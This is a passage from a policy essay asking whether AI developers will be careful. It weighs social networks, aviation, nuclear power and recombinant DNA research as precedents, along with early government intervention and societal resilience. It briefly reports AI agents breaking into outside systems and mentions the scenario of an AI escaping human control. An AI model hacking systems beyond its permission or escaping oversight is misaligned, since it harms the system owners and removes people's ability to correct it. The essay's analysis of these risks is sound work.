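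Analogies don't settle the matter. Kraus observes that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI with space probes and nuclear reactors, which make it look hard to control. Kraus adds that one could answer that nuclear weapons developed from deadly explosives, while today's AI developed from fairly harmless chat assistants. Kraus wrote this in December 2025, and it is less comforting now, after a year in which agents broke into outside systems.

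Nearly every company in the track record got a second try. YouTube changed its recommendations, Uber put back its second operator, and Microsoft overhauled Windows. If a mistake with advanced AI could be irreversible, a company that usually becomes careful only after its first disaster is not careful enough.

### Governments that act sooner

Facebook operated in Myanmar for years before any government held it accountable for what happened there, but the US government intervened before the general release of GPT-5.6. In June 2026, it asked OpenAI to release the model in stages and approved access customer by customer (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). OpenAI first offered the model to "trusted partners" so that the government could assess the model's capabilities, then released it to the public on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026),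 in *AISN #77*).

A delay of a few weeks is a modest precaution, but no regulator asked YouTube for even that before it rebuilt its recommendation system. If governments keep acting this early, AI developers have more reason to be careful than social networks had, and the old record probably overstates the second factor.

They may not, because the American interventions concerned hacking and national security, which interest governments more than flattery or loneliness. The interventions also depended on officials' discretion, and a government that fears falling behind China may want faster development next time.

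Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology, raise a further problem in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Governments can limit nuclear weapons by guarding enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and other developers can match the best models within months. A brief delay can give defenders time to prepare. But to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation permanently, a government would have to control which models anyone could publish or use, and would need more power each time the technology improved. They think that would be a lot of government control to accept for a barrier that a single technical breakthrough could remove.

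### Better recovery

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather work on the third factor, resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Resilience helps whether or not developers behave well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defense against AI's risks and argue that it should become central. They see alignment as only one defense among many. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also observes that many existing approaches focus on what models can do and how companies release them.

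Their main example is the internet worm, the kind of attack that drove Microsoft to review Windows. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a while teenagers could take down major websites. Companies responded by improving their operating systems, testing software automatically, repairing flaws faster and paying people who reported them. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Defenders also adopted attackers' tools for finding flaws, and had the advantage of knowing their own systems better.

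The same approach could reduce other dangers. A person who wanted to use AI to make a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which works whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. Schools, hospitals and power grids could get help to find and repair their weak points before attackers find them.

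In the invented example, halving the chance that recovery fails lowers the risk from 7 to 3.5 percent, nearly as much as replacing careless developers with careful ones. It also doesn't depend on changing companies that have resisted change before. But building resilience takes money and cooperation from many people, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little about it so far.

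Relying on recovery also works much better against criminals with AI than against an AI that escapes human control. A hospital can restore its files from a backup after an attack. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, nobody would be left to restore anything. Kapoor and colleagues reject the idea that superintelligence would overcome every human obstacle. Their confidence in recovery therefore rests partly on their view of what AI could do, and the record of technology companies can't confirm that view.

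### Planes, reactors and recombinant DNA

All of this assumes that Silicon Valley is the right precedent for AI. Yann LeCun prefers aviation, and others prefer nuclear power or genetic research. Each of these fields handled danger differently, so the choice of precedent alone can determine the prediction.

Aviation is the most encouraging example. Leaders of the American industry urged Congress to pass the first federal safety law in 1926 because they thought public fear of crashes was holding back their business. A manufacturer now needs a government's approval before its airliner can carry passengers, and independent investigators study the wreckage when one crashes.

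Nuclear power has a more mixed history. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) recounts that the designers of early reactors focused on producing energy at all. Their designs had serious inherent weaknesses, which engineers controlled by adding safety devices. These generally worked but failed in exceptional circumstances, as at Chernobyl in 1986. Engineers then put far more effort into reactors that are safe by design. The industry did learn, but from the kind of accident people hope to avoid with AI.

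*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens the consequences of AI to those of nuclear technology because both involve "one-way doors", steps that nobody can take back. It notes that AI spreads much more easily, because copying a model is far cheaper than building a reactor.

The best example of scientists stopping before anything went wrong comes from research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the dangers, and scientists largely complied. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. For riskier experiments, they would use sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. The US National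 Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the danger proved smaller than many had feared.

Such comparisons can be useful even when the technologies are very different. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many used that history for purposes that don't require a close match, such as borrowing concepts, learning what would fail or showing that a bold proposal was once respectable. The postwar plan to put atomic energy under international control, for example, is instructive because it failed.

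Prediction is more demanding. The argument that AI developers will be careful because airlines are works only if the two are alike in whatever made airlines careful. Hatz also passes on a relevant warning from historians of the nuclear age that history happened only once and nobody can rerun it with one thing changed.

AI developers belong to all of these classes. OpenAI is a Silicon Valley company, a seller of consumer software and a developer of technology with military uses. To reuse the invented numbers, if companies like airlines fail 30 percent of their tests and companies like social networks fail 70 percent, the choice of class alone changes the estimated risk from 3 to 7 percent. People can therefore pick the class that gives the answer they already wanted. We can avoid this by asking why people in each industry took care or failed to, and whether the same reasons apply to AI developers.

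| Reference class | What influenced its behavior | Do AI developers share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Social networks | Growth targets, slow penalties and harm that was hard to trace | Largely, though agents leave better records and governments now act sooner |
| Aviation | Frightened customers, visible crashes and approval before use | Only partly, since most governments don't require approval before a release |
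| Nuclear power | Public alarm after accidents, and regulators who can close a plant | Partly, since governments can withdraw a model, but no AI accident has been comparable |
| Recombinant DNA research | Scientists with little to sell, and a public agency that paid for much of their work | Hardly, since developers compete for customers and private investment |

For these reasons, social networks are a better guide to AI developers' incentives than Asilomar is, although the scientists at Asilomar were more like today's AI researchers in that they worried about their own work. Aviation may become a better guide if governments start requiring approval before AI systems are released.

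An argument about causes can also distinguish between companies in the same reference class, such as Uber and Waymo. Anyone who knew that Uber had removed its second operator would have had good reason to worry.
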